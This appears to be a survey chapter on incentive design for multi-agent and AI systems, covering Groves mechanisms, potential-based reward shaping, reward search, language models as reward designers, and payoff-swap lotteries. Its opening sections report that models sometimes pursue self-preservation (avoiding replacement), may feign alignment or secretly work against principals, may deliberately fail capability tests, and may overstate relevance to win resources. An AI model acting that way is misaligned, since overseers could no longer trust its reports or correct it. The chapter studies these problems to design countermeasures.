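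An agent with a known objective may still have information that the principal lacks. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), language-model agents report how relevant they are to a task, and the few with the highest reports receive a scarce resource. An agent that wants the resource therefore has a reason to overstate its relevance. The proposed design keeps this allocation rule but adds a Groves term, backed by audits, so that an agent loses more from a misreport that changes the allocation.

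#### Are multi-agent AI systems principal-agent problems?

Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, consider a supervisor, human or artificial, that divides a task among language-model agents and combines their answers. Each agent sees documents and tool results that the supervisor does not, and its internal computation is hard to read. Checking everything would defeat the purpose of delegating. They also cite evidence that models sometimes pursue goals nobody gave them, such as avoiding replacement. They conclude that the supervisor faces both private information and conflicting goals, as in the economic problem, and that mechanism design should supply the remedies. They classify an agent secretly working against its principal as moral hazard, and one pretending to be aligned until it has gained trust as adverse selection.

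The claim that agents hold hidden information is well supported. The evidence that their goals conflict is weaker, since much of it comes from simulations that deliberately threatened the model or gave it a conflicting goal. This evidence does not show how often an agent told to search a database has a goal other than searching well. Many failures may simply be mistakes, and rewarding an agent for honesty will not help if it has overlooked a document.

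The larger gap in the argument is what to pay the agent. In an example by Rauba and colleagues, a mine owner who cannot observe a worker's effort offers a bonus of 100 for a rich find, which raises expected profit from 1,000 to about 1,433. The bonus works because the owner knows that the worker wants money. If training has given a language model a goal that nobody intended, the principal does not know what to offer it. If the principal instead offers reward during training, it is changing the agent's objective rather than contracting with an agent whose objective is fixed. Rauba and colleagues acknowledge that a "contract" with a language model is ill-defined and suggest that deployment may be the closest equivalent. They also argue that customised training rewards have not prevented self-preservation goals. That is a reason to look beyond training, but the principal still would not know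 what such an agent would accept as payment.

Developers train AI models to optimise objectives, which is one reason to expect them to act rationally. But this training does not guarantee that a deployed model finds its best strategy, as the failures to delegate in the CoopEval experiments showed. An agent may therefore lie even when an incentive-compatible mechanism makes honesty optimal.

Rauba and colleagues make a stronger case for tools that do not depend on payment, such as audits and limits on what an agent can do, but they propose these as research topics and do not build or test a mechanism. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) develops a formal theory for agents whose preferences and capabilities are both unknown. The theory uses the fact that an agent can hide an ability but cannot fake one, a restriction that does not apply to preferences.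 A model that can solve a hard programming problem may fail on purpose, but one that cannot solve it cannot pass a sound test. The principal therefore only has to discourage agents from understating their abilities. If it gives the most tedious work to whichever agents pass, capable agents that dislike such work have a reason to fail, so the principal must make passing at least as attractive to them as failing.

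## Reward shaping and learned reward functions

Programs that learn by trial and error learn slowly when the reward that matters comes only at the end of a long task. A soccer program rewarded only for goals, for example, gets no signal about which earlier moves helped. Engineers therefore use reward shaping, which means adding rewards along the way. Strictly, the term covers only added rewards that speed up learning and provably leave the best behaviour unchanged, but it is also used loosely for any added reward, including one meant to change what agents do in equilibrium. A principal who wants to resolve a prisoner's dilemma needs shaping in the loose sense.

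### Rewards that leave the best behaviour unchanged

Suppose an agent moves through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, following a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each state. It values a reward t steps ahead at γᵗ times its size, where the discount factor γ is at most 1. In strict shaping, the designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

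to the reward whenever the agent moves from s to s′. With γ = 1, the agent gains a point for every point by which the potential rises and loses one for every point by which it falls.

A shaping reward for progress needs a matching loss for moving backwards. A robot that earns a point for each step towards its charger, and loses nothing for stepping away, can collect points forever by pacing back and forth. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known shaping failures to rewards that do not come from a potential. If the potential is minus the distance to the charger, the robot loses a point for each step away and regains it by stepping back.

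To prove that the best policy stays the same, add up the extra rewards over a task of k steps:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵏ⁻¹[γΦ(sₖ) − Φ(sₖ₋₁)] = γᵏΦ(sₖ) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential between the first and last states appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The designer sets the potential of any final state to zero, which leaves only −Φ(s₀). If the task never ends, γᵏΦ(sₖ) goes to zero, provided that γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Either way, the total shaping reward depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's total reward changes by the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change.

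The ideal potential of a state is the total reward that the best policy would collect from then on. With this potential, the agent could judge each move by its immediate shaped reward alone. But a designer who knew these values would already have solved the task, so in practice the potential is an estimate based on, for example, the distance to a goal or the number of subgoals reached.

### Strict shaping with several agents

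In a stochastic game, the state changes with the actions of all the agents, and each agent has its own reward. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, prove that strict shaping leaves the equilibria of such a game unchanged, even if each agent has a different potential. If the other agents' policies stay fixed, an agent faces a single-agent problem, and the extra rewards again add up to a constant. Shaping therefore doesn't change the agent's best responses, so it doesn't change the equilibria, in which every agent plays a best response. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko published a proof of this part while the 2011 article was under review.

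Lu and colleagues also prove the converse, that any bonus not derived from a potential changes the equilibrium of some game. Their construction uses three states, and an agent can go from the start to the end either directly or through a halfway state. Suppose the bonuses add up to 1 on the direct route and 3 on the detour. No potential could produce this difference, because both routes begin and end in the same state. If the true reward is 1 for the direct route and 0 for the detour, the agent goes directly without the bonuses but takes the detour with them, for a total of 3 instead of 2. In general, the true reward for the direct route is half the difference between the two routes' bonuses, which is enough to make the agent choose that route without the bonuses but too little to offset the difference. Ng and colleagues had already proved that the potential form is necessary for a single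 agent.

The converse concerns guarantees that hold for every game. In a particular game, a bonus that does not come from a potential may still leave the equilibria unchanged. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, defection is still dominant after adding a bonus of 0.5 for cooperating.

The one-shot prisoner's dilemma ends after a single decision. Strict shaping requires final potentials to be zero, so it adds the same amount, −Φ(s₀), to an agent's payoff in all four cells. If Φ(s₀) is 2, the payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1 become 1, −2, 3 and −1, and defecting is still better by 2 against a cooperator and by 1 against a defector. No potential that follows this rule can make cooperation an equilibrium. Leaving a potential of 3 in the final state that follows cooperation would do so, but it breaks the rule and amounts to a bonus of 3 for cooperating.

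#### Choosing between equilibria in the stag hunt

Strict shaping can do more in the stag hunt, where the efficient outcome is already an equilibrium and the agents only have to find it. Many learning programs keep estimates, called Q-values, of the total reward each action will lead to. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with strict shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial Q-values come from the potential. Shaping therefore has the same effect as changing the initial Q-values, which can determine where learning ends in a game with several equilibria.

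Suppose each hunter first walks to the forest, where the stag lives, or to the meadow, where the hares are. The designer sets the potential to 4 at the start, 4 in the forest and 3 in the meadow, which is what each place is worth if the other hunter goes for the stag. With γ = 1, walking to the forest brings an immediate reward of 0 and walking to the meadow brings −1. Each hunter goes wherever the immediate reward plus its estimate of what follows is higher, and all estimates start at zero. Both walk to the forest on the first day, catch the stag and have no reason to change. Without shaping, both places look equally good at first, so the hunters choose at random. With probability 1/4 they both choose the forest, and they stay there. Otherwise at least one of them catches a hare and keeps returning to the meadow, and the other eventually joins it.

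The advantage disappears if hunters keep experimenting and spend more than a quarter of their days in the meadow, because going after the stag then yields less than 3 on average and they learn to prefer hares. A badly chosen potential can also lead them to the worse equilibrium from the start. Garrido-Merchán notes that strict shaping preserves the set of equilibria but not which one the agents reach.

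*ARMS* (Abboud and Gal, 2026) uses a different condition for preserving equilibria. It learns a new reward function from a sparse one by comparing pairs of complete runs. If the new function ranks every run as the old one did, and nothing in the game is random, each agent's best responses stay the same. This condition allows changes that potential-based shaping does not. In the stag hunt, raising the payoff for a shared stag from 4 to 10 preserves the ranking, since the other payoffs are 3 and 0. Both pure equilibria remain, but a hunter now needs to be only 30% confident that the other will hunt stag, down from 75%, to do the same. The guarantee fails if agents randomise, because average payoffs depend on the size of the payoffs as well as their order.

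### Searching for rewards that change behaviour

A bonus of more than 2 for cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is shaping in the loose sense, and so is Pigou's toll. In small games a principal can calculate the right amount by hand. In larger ones it has to search, and the search has two levels. The outer level proposes a reward, the inner level lets agents learn under it, and the principal scores the resulting behaviour and proposes another. Formally, it looks for

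the w that maximises J(w, π), where π is an equilibrium under the rewards Rᵢ + Θ(w).

Here Rᵢ is agent i's own reward, Θ(w) is the added incentive with adjustable settings w, and J is the principal's score, which may subtract the cost of payments.

This is difficult even in the prisoner's dilemma. If the principal offers a bonus of b for cooperating and scores outcomes only by welfare before payments, the score at the pure equilibria is 2 for b below 1, 5 for b between 1 and 2, and 6 for b above 2. Small changes in b usually leave the score unchanged, so a search that follows the score's slope gets no guidance until it happens to cross a threshold.

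#### Treating the agents as a black box

*Coordinating the Crowd* (Mguni, Sison and colleagues, 2019) uses Bayesian optimisation for the outer level. This method builds a statistical model of the scores seen so far and tries the settings with the greatest expected improvement. It works without gradients and needs few trials, which is important because each trial requires training the agents until their behaviour settles.

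One test of the method used a simulated part of London's road network with 8 junctions and 13 roads. The principal aimed to even out the traffic on certain roads. After 150 rounds of the outer search, it had found three roads to toll, and the drivers' total travel costs had fallen considerably. In another test, the principal changed the rewards of 2,000 agents choosing locations, a model of freelance taxi drivers who crowd into the same districts.

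The theory behind the method covers potential games. In these games, when one agent alone changes its action, a function of everyone's actions changes by exactly as much as that agent's payoff. This function is unrelated to the potential in strict shaping. Mguni and colleagues argue that equilibria in these games change continuously with the incentives, which would make the search easier. This seems too strong as a general claim. The prisoner's dilemma is a potential game, where the function equals 0, 2 and 3 for zero, one and two defectors. Its pure equilibria jump when the bonus passes 1 and 2.

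#### Following the agents' learning

In *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the principal adjusts the incentive while the agents are still learning. It calculates how a small change in the incentive would alter the agents' next learning step, and how that step would alter welfare. Multiplying the two gives the meta-gradient, the slope of welfare with respect to the incentive, which the principal uses to update the incentive.

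Raising a bonus for cooperation can increase welfare during learning even when it does not change the equilibrium. Suppose a learning agent faces a defector and cooperates with probability p. With a bonus of b for cooperating, its expected payoff is pb + (1 − p), so each learning step changes p by α(b − 1), where α is the learning rate. Expected welfare before payments is 2 + 3p, so a small increase in b raises welfare after the next step by 3α times that increase. This holds even when b is below 1 and the agent is drifting towards defection, because a larger bonus slows the drift. The principal therefore has a reason to keep raising b until it exceeds 1, when the agent starts to drift towards cooperation.

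The researchers tested this in a game called Escape Room, where an agent gains a reward of 10 by leaving through a door, but only if a set number of others each lose 1 by pulling a lever. With five agents and two needed at the lever, the best possible total is 3 × 10 − 2 = 28, or about 26 after the principal has given each lever-puller slightly more than 1. The meta-gradient method reached about 26, and it reached the optimum of about 40 with ten agents and five at the lever. An ordinary reinforcement learning program in the principal's role succeeded in only one of eight runs, the one with the random seed on which the researchers had tuned it. The program evaluated each incentive by the reward in the same episode, but incentives work only by changing what agents do in later episodes.

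In a simulated economy, the same method set tax rates to maximise productivity multiplied by equality. It scored higher than the US federal tax schedule on this measure, with higher productivity but lower equality. However, one run shows the danger of looking only one learning step ahead. Early on, the principal taxed skilled agents heavily, which made incomes nearly equal and gave it a high score. The skilled agents then learned to work less, and productivity collapsed before the principal changed its tax policy.

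#### Evolving the rewards

*Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) evolves part of each agent's reward. Five agents at a time played Clean Up or Harvest, river-cleaning and apple-picking games in which selfish agents do badly. Each agent had a small neural network that used all the agents' recent rewards to compute an extra reward for that agent. Agents learned within their lifetimes, while the reward networks changed more slowly through copying and mutation.

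The results depended on whose score the researchers used to select reward networks. When each agent had its own network, selected by that agent's own score, the group did no better in Clean Up than without reward networks and only moderately better in Harvest. Selection had favored selfish reward networks, so the dilemma between individual and group interests recurred in the selection of networks. When all five agents in an episode shared a network selected by the group's total score, they did as well as agents with a reward that earlier researchers had designed by hand. The evolved rewards also differed between the games. In Clean Up, it was enough for agents to find other agents' rewards rewarding, much as under reward exchange, while Harvest seemed to need something more complicated.

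### Spending a fixed budget of bonuses

The search is hard even with only one agent, a principal that knows everything, and no learning. *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs*, by Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues, studies Markov decision processes, which are stochastic games with a single agent. The principal has its own interests and can attach bonuses to the agent's actions, within a total budget of B. Unlike in k-implementation, bonuses the agent never collects also count towards the budget.

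In one of their examples, the agent's favourite route is worth 8 to the agent and 2 to the principal. A second route is worth 7 to the agent and 3.5 to the principal, and a third is worth 6 and 5. With a budget of 1, the principal can raise the second route's value to the agent to 8 and get 3.5, provided that the agent breaks the tie in the principal's favour. With a budget of 0.99, the agent would still take its favourite route. With a budget of 2, the principal could raise the third route to 8 and get 5, given the same tie-breaking.

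The problem is much harder when chance affects where the agent ends up. Suppose the agent reaches one of several junctions at random, and each requires a different bonus to make the agent turn the way the principal wants. With a limited budget, the principal must choose where to offer bonuses. If the required bonuses are 5, 4 and 3, the turns are worth 10, 7 and 6, and the budget is 7, the principal gets 10 by rewarding the most valuable turn but 13 by rewarding the other two. This is the knapsack problem of packing the most value into a limited space, so finding the best bonuses is NP-hard. Ben-Porat and colleagues give fast approximations for two broad classes of problem. For example, when the possible states branch out like a tree, their algorithm matches the best result for a budget of B by spending slightly more than B.

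The best design often leaves the agent indifferent, because offering a larger reward would waste budget. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2024) show in *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* that the principal can then do much worse if the agent breaks ties the other way, if the principal has slightly misjudged the agent's rewards, or if the agent sometimes makes mistakes. They prove that a robust design exists if the principal could get its best result without using up the budget. In the example with three routes, a principal with a budget of 1.2 could offer all of it for the second route, making that route worth 8.2 to the agent. The principal would then get 3.5 even if it had overestimated the agent's liking for that route by less than 0.2. With a budget of exactly 1, it would have no such margin.

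### Language models as reward designers

Language models can now write the code for reward functions. *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) argues that people should describe the behaviour they want in ordinary language and let a model translate it into a reward. It claims that a sentence about robots working together without collisions is more expressive than any numerical function. The translation saves work, but the agents still learn from the numbers the code produces, and those numbers can create bad incentives whether a person or a model wrote the code.

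Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, studied such failures in Overcooked, a game in which two chefs make soup. In one kitchen, a counter separates the chefs, so one must pass ingredients to the other. Only a soup with three onions earns the delivery reward of 20. The game also has built-in bonuses, including 3 for putting an ingredient in the pot and 5 for picking up a cooked soup, even one that would earn nothing on delivery. Agents trained with these bonuses delivered 407 soups in 150 test episodes, but none earned the delivery reward, and 386 contained only one onion.

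The researchers asked a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, to repair the rewards. It could read the game's code, inspect earlier results and run short training tests. In one condition it also received measurements of the incentives, such as how much more a chef earned by picking up a worthless soup than by standing still. In another it did not receive these measurements. A third condition followed Eureka, an earlier method in which the model sees training statistics and writes a program without using tools. Each search could use up to six full training runs of 409,600 steps. The researchers then trained new agents with each final reward, using five new random seeds. They also ran tests in a kitchen where each chef could work alone and in a foraging game where two agents had to collect food together.

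| Reward | Divided kitchen | Open kitchen | Foraging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final task reward only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.704 |
| Hand-written, bonuses shared equally | 65.6 | 194.8 | 0.664 |
| Eureka-style search | 65.1 | 345.3 | 0.742 |
| Language model without measurements | 37.3 | 372.1 | 0.747 |
| Language model with measurements | 87.2 | 380.4 | 0.882 |

The model with measurements came first in all three games, but the evidence for its advantage is moderate. In the divided kitchen, the 95% confidence interval for its lead over the hand-written reward runs from −8.8 to 50.3. With twice as much training, its lead over the Eureka-style search shrank to 4.9 points. Each search ran only once, so another run might have found a better or worse reward.

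Urgun and Gungor also tested changing only how the chefs split the credit. Under the repaired reward, when the cook put an ingredient in the pot, the cook received 4.5 points and the supplier 1.5. Giving all 6 points to the cook left the team's total reward unchanged, but the average score fell by 67.7 points, to 0.4, and useful ingredient placements fell from 13.8 to 2.1 per episode. The score also fell to 0.4 when only the acting chef received the hand-written bonuses.

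The supplier still received half of the 20 points for every soup delivered, so supplying onions was worthwhile once the cook used them properly. But early in training the chefs almost never deliver a good soup, so a supplier without intermediate credit has little chance to learn that supplying onions is worthwhile. The failure looks more like a stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma. It also depends on each agent learning from its own reward, because the division of credit would not affect agents that learn from the team's total.

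Language models can also redesign the process that produces the agents' program. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to improve a system in which another model writes a program to control every agent in a game. Claude could change the instructions, feedback, helper functions and number of attempts, and it kept only changes that raised a chosen score. In a ten-agent version of Clean Up, that score was either the total reward or the reward of the worst-off agent. Each row below averages two runs.

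| Model writing the program | Score to raise | Total reward per step | Worst-off agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Total | 3.20 | −211 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Worst-off | 3.16 | 290 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Total | 3.12 | −196 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Worst-off | 2.57 | 179 |

The original, hand-designed system averaged totals of 1.93 with Gemini and 0.86 with Sonnet. When the goal was to maximize total reward, the redesigned systems always assigned the cleaning to the same agents. When the goal was to maximize the worst-off agent's reward, all four runs added an explicit way to share the cleaning, usually by taking turns, although the instructions had not suggested this. With Gemini, sharing the work reduced the total by only about 1%.

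Gallego notes that these are not equilibria. A single program directs all ten agents, so an agent assigned to clean cannot leave to pick apples. The experiment is therefore a case in which the principal dictates actions. It shows that a language model can find good joint plans and that the plan it finds depends heavily on the score it has to raise. Self-interested agents would still need a reason to follow that plan.

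### Why a good search result may not last

Two-level searches take a lot of computation because the inner level has to run again for every proposal. The search for London tolls took 150 rounds, and the simulated drivers had to learn from scratch in each one. Each search for repairs to the soup game took up to about 2.5 million training steps, for two agents in a tiny kitchen. With meta-gradients, the principal doesn't have to wait for the agents to settle, but it needs access to their internal parameters, or at least a good imitation of them.

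A subtler problem is that the same reward can lead to different equilibria at the inner level. In a stag hunt, for example, one training run may end with a welfare of 8 and the next with 6. A search that tries each proposal only once can therefore favor a reward because of a lucky run. The soup experiments probably show this variation between runs. After double training in the divided kitchen, the reward designed without measurements averaged 101.9, but two of its five runs scored almost nothing. Repeating each trial and judging the reward by its worst run would be safer, though it would take several times as much computation.

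A reward may also fail when the learners change. Researchers find a reward by observing how particular programs learn, and programs that learn by a different method, or human drivers, may respond to it differently. Wang and colleagues reduced this risk by pairing each reward network with randomly chosen policies, so that no network could specialise in particular partners. Their approach still covers only policies that learn in the same way.

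Sometimes the reward function changes during training. Abboud and Gal trained agents to navigate around one another on a grid while updating the reward function from the agents' behaviour. With too little exploration, the agents fell into repetitive movements, which the learned reward then reinforced. More exploration reduced the problem.

All of these searches also assume that the principal knows the agents' rewards or can get an honest measure of their responses. Yang and colleagues argue that truthful reporting is generally not an issue in such simulations, since a learning program's preferences are its reward function. That is reasonable when the principal can read the programs' rewards, but the revelation principle still applies when programs act for people with private information.

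### Four approaches compared

The table compares strict shaping with the three approaches from earlier sections. It has no row for loose shaping, because that amounts to assigning objectives if the principal can write the whole reward, and to making payments if the principal can only add to an existing reward.

| Approach | What the principal controls | What it must know | What it can guarantee | Main risks |
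|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned objectives | Each agent's whole objective | How to measure welfare and, for difference rewards, what welfare would have been under a default action | The efficient outcome is an equilibrium under team or difference rewards | Other, worse equilibria; signals too noisy to learn from |
| Payments | Additions to payoffs the agents already have | The agents' payoffs, and whatever actions or results the payments depend on | If it can see actions, it can make any single pure outcome dominant at a known cost | High cost; agents who doubt the promise or make side deals; too little effort if a team must divide its whole output |
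| Mechanism design | How outcomes and transfers depend on reports | Which types are possible, but not which ones the agents have | Under Groves transfers, honesty is dominant and the outcome efficient | Budget deficits, collusion, and agents who refuse to take part |
| Strict shaping | Extra rewards that come from a potential | Roughly how promising each state is | The equilibria stay the same | No help if the efficient outcome is not an equilibrium; a poor potential can slow learning or lead to a worse equilibrium |

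## Agents that act before learning their own objective

A principal can also change what agents do by controlling when they learn whose payoff they will receive. The agents first make irreversible choices, and a lottery then assigns a payoff to each agent. Suppose a company may swap two division managers next year. Each manager then has a reason not to strip the other's division of staff this year. The managers face role uncertainty because they know how their actions will affect each division but not which one they will run next year.

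### The impartial observer

Economists first used role uncertainty to judge societies. William Vickrey in 1945 and John Harsanyi in 1953 independently imagined an observer who knows what every member of a society earns but not which member they will be. Vickrey compared the observer to a person choosing which of several economies to join, with an equal chance of ending up in anyone's position. Both concluded that the observer would rank societies by their members' average utility. Harsanyi later assumed that the observer doesn't know their own tastes either, and so must judge each life by the preferences of the person living it.

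Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, reconstructs Harsanyi's argument from four premises:

1. The observer compares risky prospects by their expected utility.
2. One state of society is morally better than another if the observer would rather have an equal chance of being each person in it.
3. When the observer imagines being a particular person, they adopt that person's own ranking of the states.
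4. All observers agree on comparisons between people, such as whether it is better to be Ann in one state or Bob in another.

It follows that the moral value of a state x is the average

w(x) = (1/n)[u₁(x) + … + uₙ(x)],

where uⱼ represents the preferences of person j. The first two premises produce the average, the third makes each term reflect the person concerned, and the fourth gives every observer the same formula.

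Critics have attacked all four. Not knowing who you will be does not make you equally likely to be anyone. John Rawls, who made the "veil of ignorance" famous, thought the observer should not use probabilities at all. This objection matters less for incentive design, because a principal can make the chances equal by tossing a coin.

Comparing utilities between people is harder. Mongin imagines a rich, worried banker and a poor, light-hearted shoemaker who understand each other's lives perfectly. Each might still prefer to be the other. If such disagreements are possible, each observer has a different formula. The scale of each person's utility is also arbitrary. Doubling all of one person's numbers leaves the preferences they describe unchanged, but it doubles that person's weight in the sum.

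The treatment of risk is also open to dispute. Suppose one society pays its two members 9 and 1, and another pays them 4 each. An observer who maximises expected income prefers the first, because its expected income is 5 rather than 4. An observer whose utility is the square root of income is indifferent, because expected utility is 2 in both societies. People differ in how much risk they accept, and it is not obvious why their attitude to risk should determine how much inequality a society ought to accept.

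Grant, Kajii and colleagues (2011), in *Equally-Distributed Equivalent Utility, Ex Post Egalitarianism and Utilitarianism*, discuss an objection by Marc Fleurbaey that applies even if everyone agrees about risk. Suppose a coin toss gives one of two people a good worth 1 and the other nothing, while a compromise gives each of them 0.5. Harsanyi's observer is indifferent between these options, but the coin toss is certain to leave the two people unequal. Grant and colleagues describe an observer who first converts each final distribution into an equal distribution that is just as good, and only then averages over chance. If this observer converts with square roots, the coin toss is worth ((√1 + √0)/2)² = 0.25, which is less than the 0.5 from the compromise.

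These objections are weaker when the agents are programs, because a principal that writes their objectives can put them all on one scale and have each program maximise its expected payoff. But the principal still has to decide how these payoffs relate to the interests of the people the programs serve, and the objections apply fully to that decision.

### Swapping payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma

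Suppose two agents play the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, and the principal then swaps their payoffs with probability q. An agent that cooperates with a cooperator gets 3 either way. An agent that defects on a cooperator gets 5 without a swap and 0 with one, for an average of 5(1 − q). Cooperating is therefore at least as good when 5(1 − q) ≤ 3, or q ≥ 0.4. Against a defector, an agent gets 5q on average by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so cooperating is at least as good when q ≥ 0.2.

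| Chance of a swap | Best reply to a cooperator | Best reply to a defector | Pure equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | Defect | Defect | Both defect |
| Between 0.2 and 0.4 | Defect | Cooperate | Exactly one defects |
| Above 0.4 | Cooperate | Cooperate | Both cooperate |

If two agents swap payoffs with probability q, each agent's expected payoff is 1 − q times its own payoff plus q times the other's. Reward exchange in which agents keep a share of 1 − q has the same formula, so for agents that maximise expected payoffs, a 40% chance of a swap has the same effect as exchanging 40% of rewards. The same is true in larger groups if an agent that loses its own payoff is equally likely to get anyone else's. In the groups of a hundred described earlier, where agents could keep only about 3% of their rewards, the lottery would have to give each agent someone else's payoff about 97% of the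 time.

With two agents, a fair coin makes each agent's expected payoff half of total welfare, so it gives them the same incentives as a team reward. It also has the same weakness, since both agents hunting hare is still an equilibrium in the stag hunt. If q is above 1/2, each agent cares more about the other's payoff than about its own. This does no harm in the prisoner's dilemma, but it can lower total welfare in other games. For example, if q is above 0.6, an agent would give up 3 to provide the other with 2.

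The lottery no longer matches reward exchange if agents dislike risk. Suppose an agent maximises the expected square root of its payoff. It cooperates with a cooperator once q is above about 0.23, because defecting is a gamble between 5 and 0. Cooperating with a defector is also a gamble, so the agent prefers to defect for a certain payoff of 1 until q reaches about 0.45. Between these values, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, so the lottery turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Reward exchange involves no gamble, so its threshold stays at 40%.

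The lottery also slows learning. With a fair coin, defecting on a cooperator yields 5 or 0, which averages 0.5 less than the certain 3 from cooperating. A learning program would have to defect about 100 times before this difference was twice the standard error. Under an equal exchange of rewards, it would get exactly 2.5 the first time it defected. A principal that can divide payoffs will therefore usually do better with reward exchange. The lottery is more useful for things that are hard to divide, such as a job or a place to live.

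### Why the choices must be binding

Role uncertainty affects only the choices that agents make while it lasts. Suppose the principal tosses a fair coin to decide whether to swap the agents' payoffs and announces the result while the agents can still change their actions. Each agent defects if there is no swap, because it keeps its own payoff, and cooperates if there is one, because it receives the other's. Welfare is 2 without a swap and 6 with one, for an average of 4. It would always be 6 if the agents could not change their actions after the announcement.

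An agent that plays repeatedly may discover its role without being told. Suppose one coin toss sets the roles for a series of rounds, the agents see their payoffs after each round, and the other agent always cooperates. An agent that always cooperates gets 3 per round and doesn't learn its role, because both roles receive the same payoff from mutual cooperation. If it defects once, it gets 5 or 0, and either result reveals its role. This test lowers its expected payoff for that round by 0.5. In every later round, it can defect for 5 if it keeps its own payoff or cooperate for 3 if it doesn't, for an average of 4. The test is worthwhile if at least one more round follows. To prevent this, the principal can toss the coin again after every round or withhold all payoffs until the end.

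The principal has to ensure that agents make all the important choices before they learn their objectives. Managers who may swap places by lottery next year have a reason to protect each other's divisions, but they lose it once the company announces that they are staying. If they can do as much damage after the announcement as before it, the lottery achieves little.

### Unequal stakes, doubts, leaks and refusals

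The threshold of 0.4 assumes that the two agents have the same payoffs at stake. If all of agent 2's payoffs are twice as large, it gains 4 by defecting on a cooperator, while agent 1 still loses only 3. Agent 2 then cooperates with a cooperator only if q is at least 4/7, or about 0.57. With a fair coin, agent 2 defects and agent 1 cooperates. Judging whether this outcome is efficient requires comparing the agents' utilities. If agent 2's payoffs really are worth twice as much, the outcome is efficient, because agent 2's lone defection gives a welfare of 10, against 9 for mutual cooperation. If the principal merely recorded agent 2's payoffs in smaller units, the design has given agent 2 too much weight.

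Agents also act on their own estimate of q, which may be wrong. If the principal announces a fair coin but one agent thinks the chance of a swap is only 0.3, that agent expects 3.5 from defecting on a cooperator, so it defects. An agent that puts the chance below 0.2 defects whatever the other does. The principal therefore needs a lottery that the agents can check, such as a public draw.

Leaked information can do the same damage. Suppose the coin is fair but an agent gets a hint that it will keep its own payoff. If such hints are right 70% of the time, the agent puts the chance of a swap at 30% and defects on a cooperator. It would do the same after any hint that is right more than 60% of the time. The principal can make the design more resistant to leaks by choosing a higher q. At q = 0.8, the agents in the prisoner's dilemma would still cooperate after hints that were right up to about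 86% of the time. In other games, however, such a high q could lead agents to sacrifice too much for each other. Leaks cause a similar problem for designs that hide how the principal will measure performance.

Finally, an agent may refuse to take part. Suppose agent 2 has a fixed income of 10 on top of its payoffs from the game, and the lottery covers this income too. The income does not affect which action is best, so the threshold stays at 0.4. Without the lottery, both agents defect and agent 2 receives a total of 11. With q = 0.4, both cooperate, but agent 2 expects only 0.6 × 13 + 0.4 × 3 = 9, so it refuses, even though the lottery would raise welfare from 12 to 16. It would accept a q of up to 0.2, which is too low to make cooperation dominant. Agent 1, whose expected payoff rises from 1 to 7, could pay agent 2 slightly more than 2 to join, or the principal could leave the fixed income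 out of the lottery.

An agent that joined willingly may still want to leave afterwards. Agent 2, for example, gets 3 instead of 13 if the lottery moves it to the poorer position. Its consent must therefore be binding, just as its actions are.

### Role uncertainty in the laboratory

Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2024), in *Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation*, tested whether people are less selfish when they do not know their role. In each decision, an active player could gain G by imposing a loss L on a passive player. Subjects made some decisions knowing that they were the active player. For the others, they knew only that they had an equal chance of either role, and said what they would do if they became the active player. The researchers described half the decisions in neutral terms and the other half as selling a defective good to a buyer.

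Subjects made the selfish choice significantly less often when the role uncertainty was explicit, and more often when the researchers described it as a sale. Several earlier experiments found that people were more generous before learning their roles, while others found little or no difference.

Self-interest does not explain the result. A subject's choice takes effect only if the subject turns out to be the active player, in which case the selfish option brings a gain of G. If the subject turns out to be passive, the loss depends on the other person's choice. Someone who cared only about their own expected payoff would therefore be selfish in both conditions. Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe suggest instead that people partly ask themselves what they would get if everyone chose as they do, and that thinking about both roles prompts this question. In their model, a subject who considers both roles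 is willing to make the selfish choice if

G − κL ≥ β(G + L),

where κ is the weight on this moral question and β is the dislike of being further ahead of the other person. Without the role uncertainty, the term κL disappears. If G is 10, L is 20, β is 0.2 and κ is 0.3, for example, the subject takes the gain when the role is known (10 is more than 6) but not when it is uncertain (4 is less than 6).

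There are two kinds of role uncertainty, and only one changes a self-interested agent's incentives. Swapping payoffs after play changes them because a defector may then bear the loss it caused, whereas subjects in the experiment never bore the losses they caused.

A principal can remove this difference by making every agent follow the same plan. Suppose again that G is 10 and L is 20. An agent that writes a plan only for itself gains 5 on average by planning to take the 10, whatever the other agent plans. If it has to write one plan for both agents, planning to take gives it an average of (10 − 20)/2 = −5, so it plans not to take. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (2022) gives laws and household robots as examples where someone must write the plan before knowing who will be in which situation. If everyone is equally likely to end up in each situation,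 the choice of plans is a symmetric game even though the situations differ.

### Signing before types are known

The same timing helps agents that have private information. In the mechanisms discussed earlier, agents knew their types when they decided whether to take part, and those with unfavourable types could refuse. If agents instead sign a binding contract before learning their types, each has to gain only on average over its possible types.

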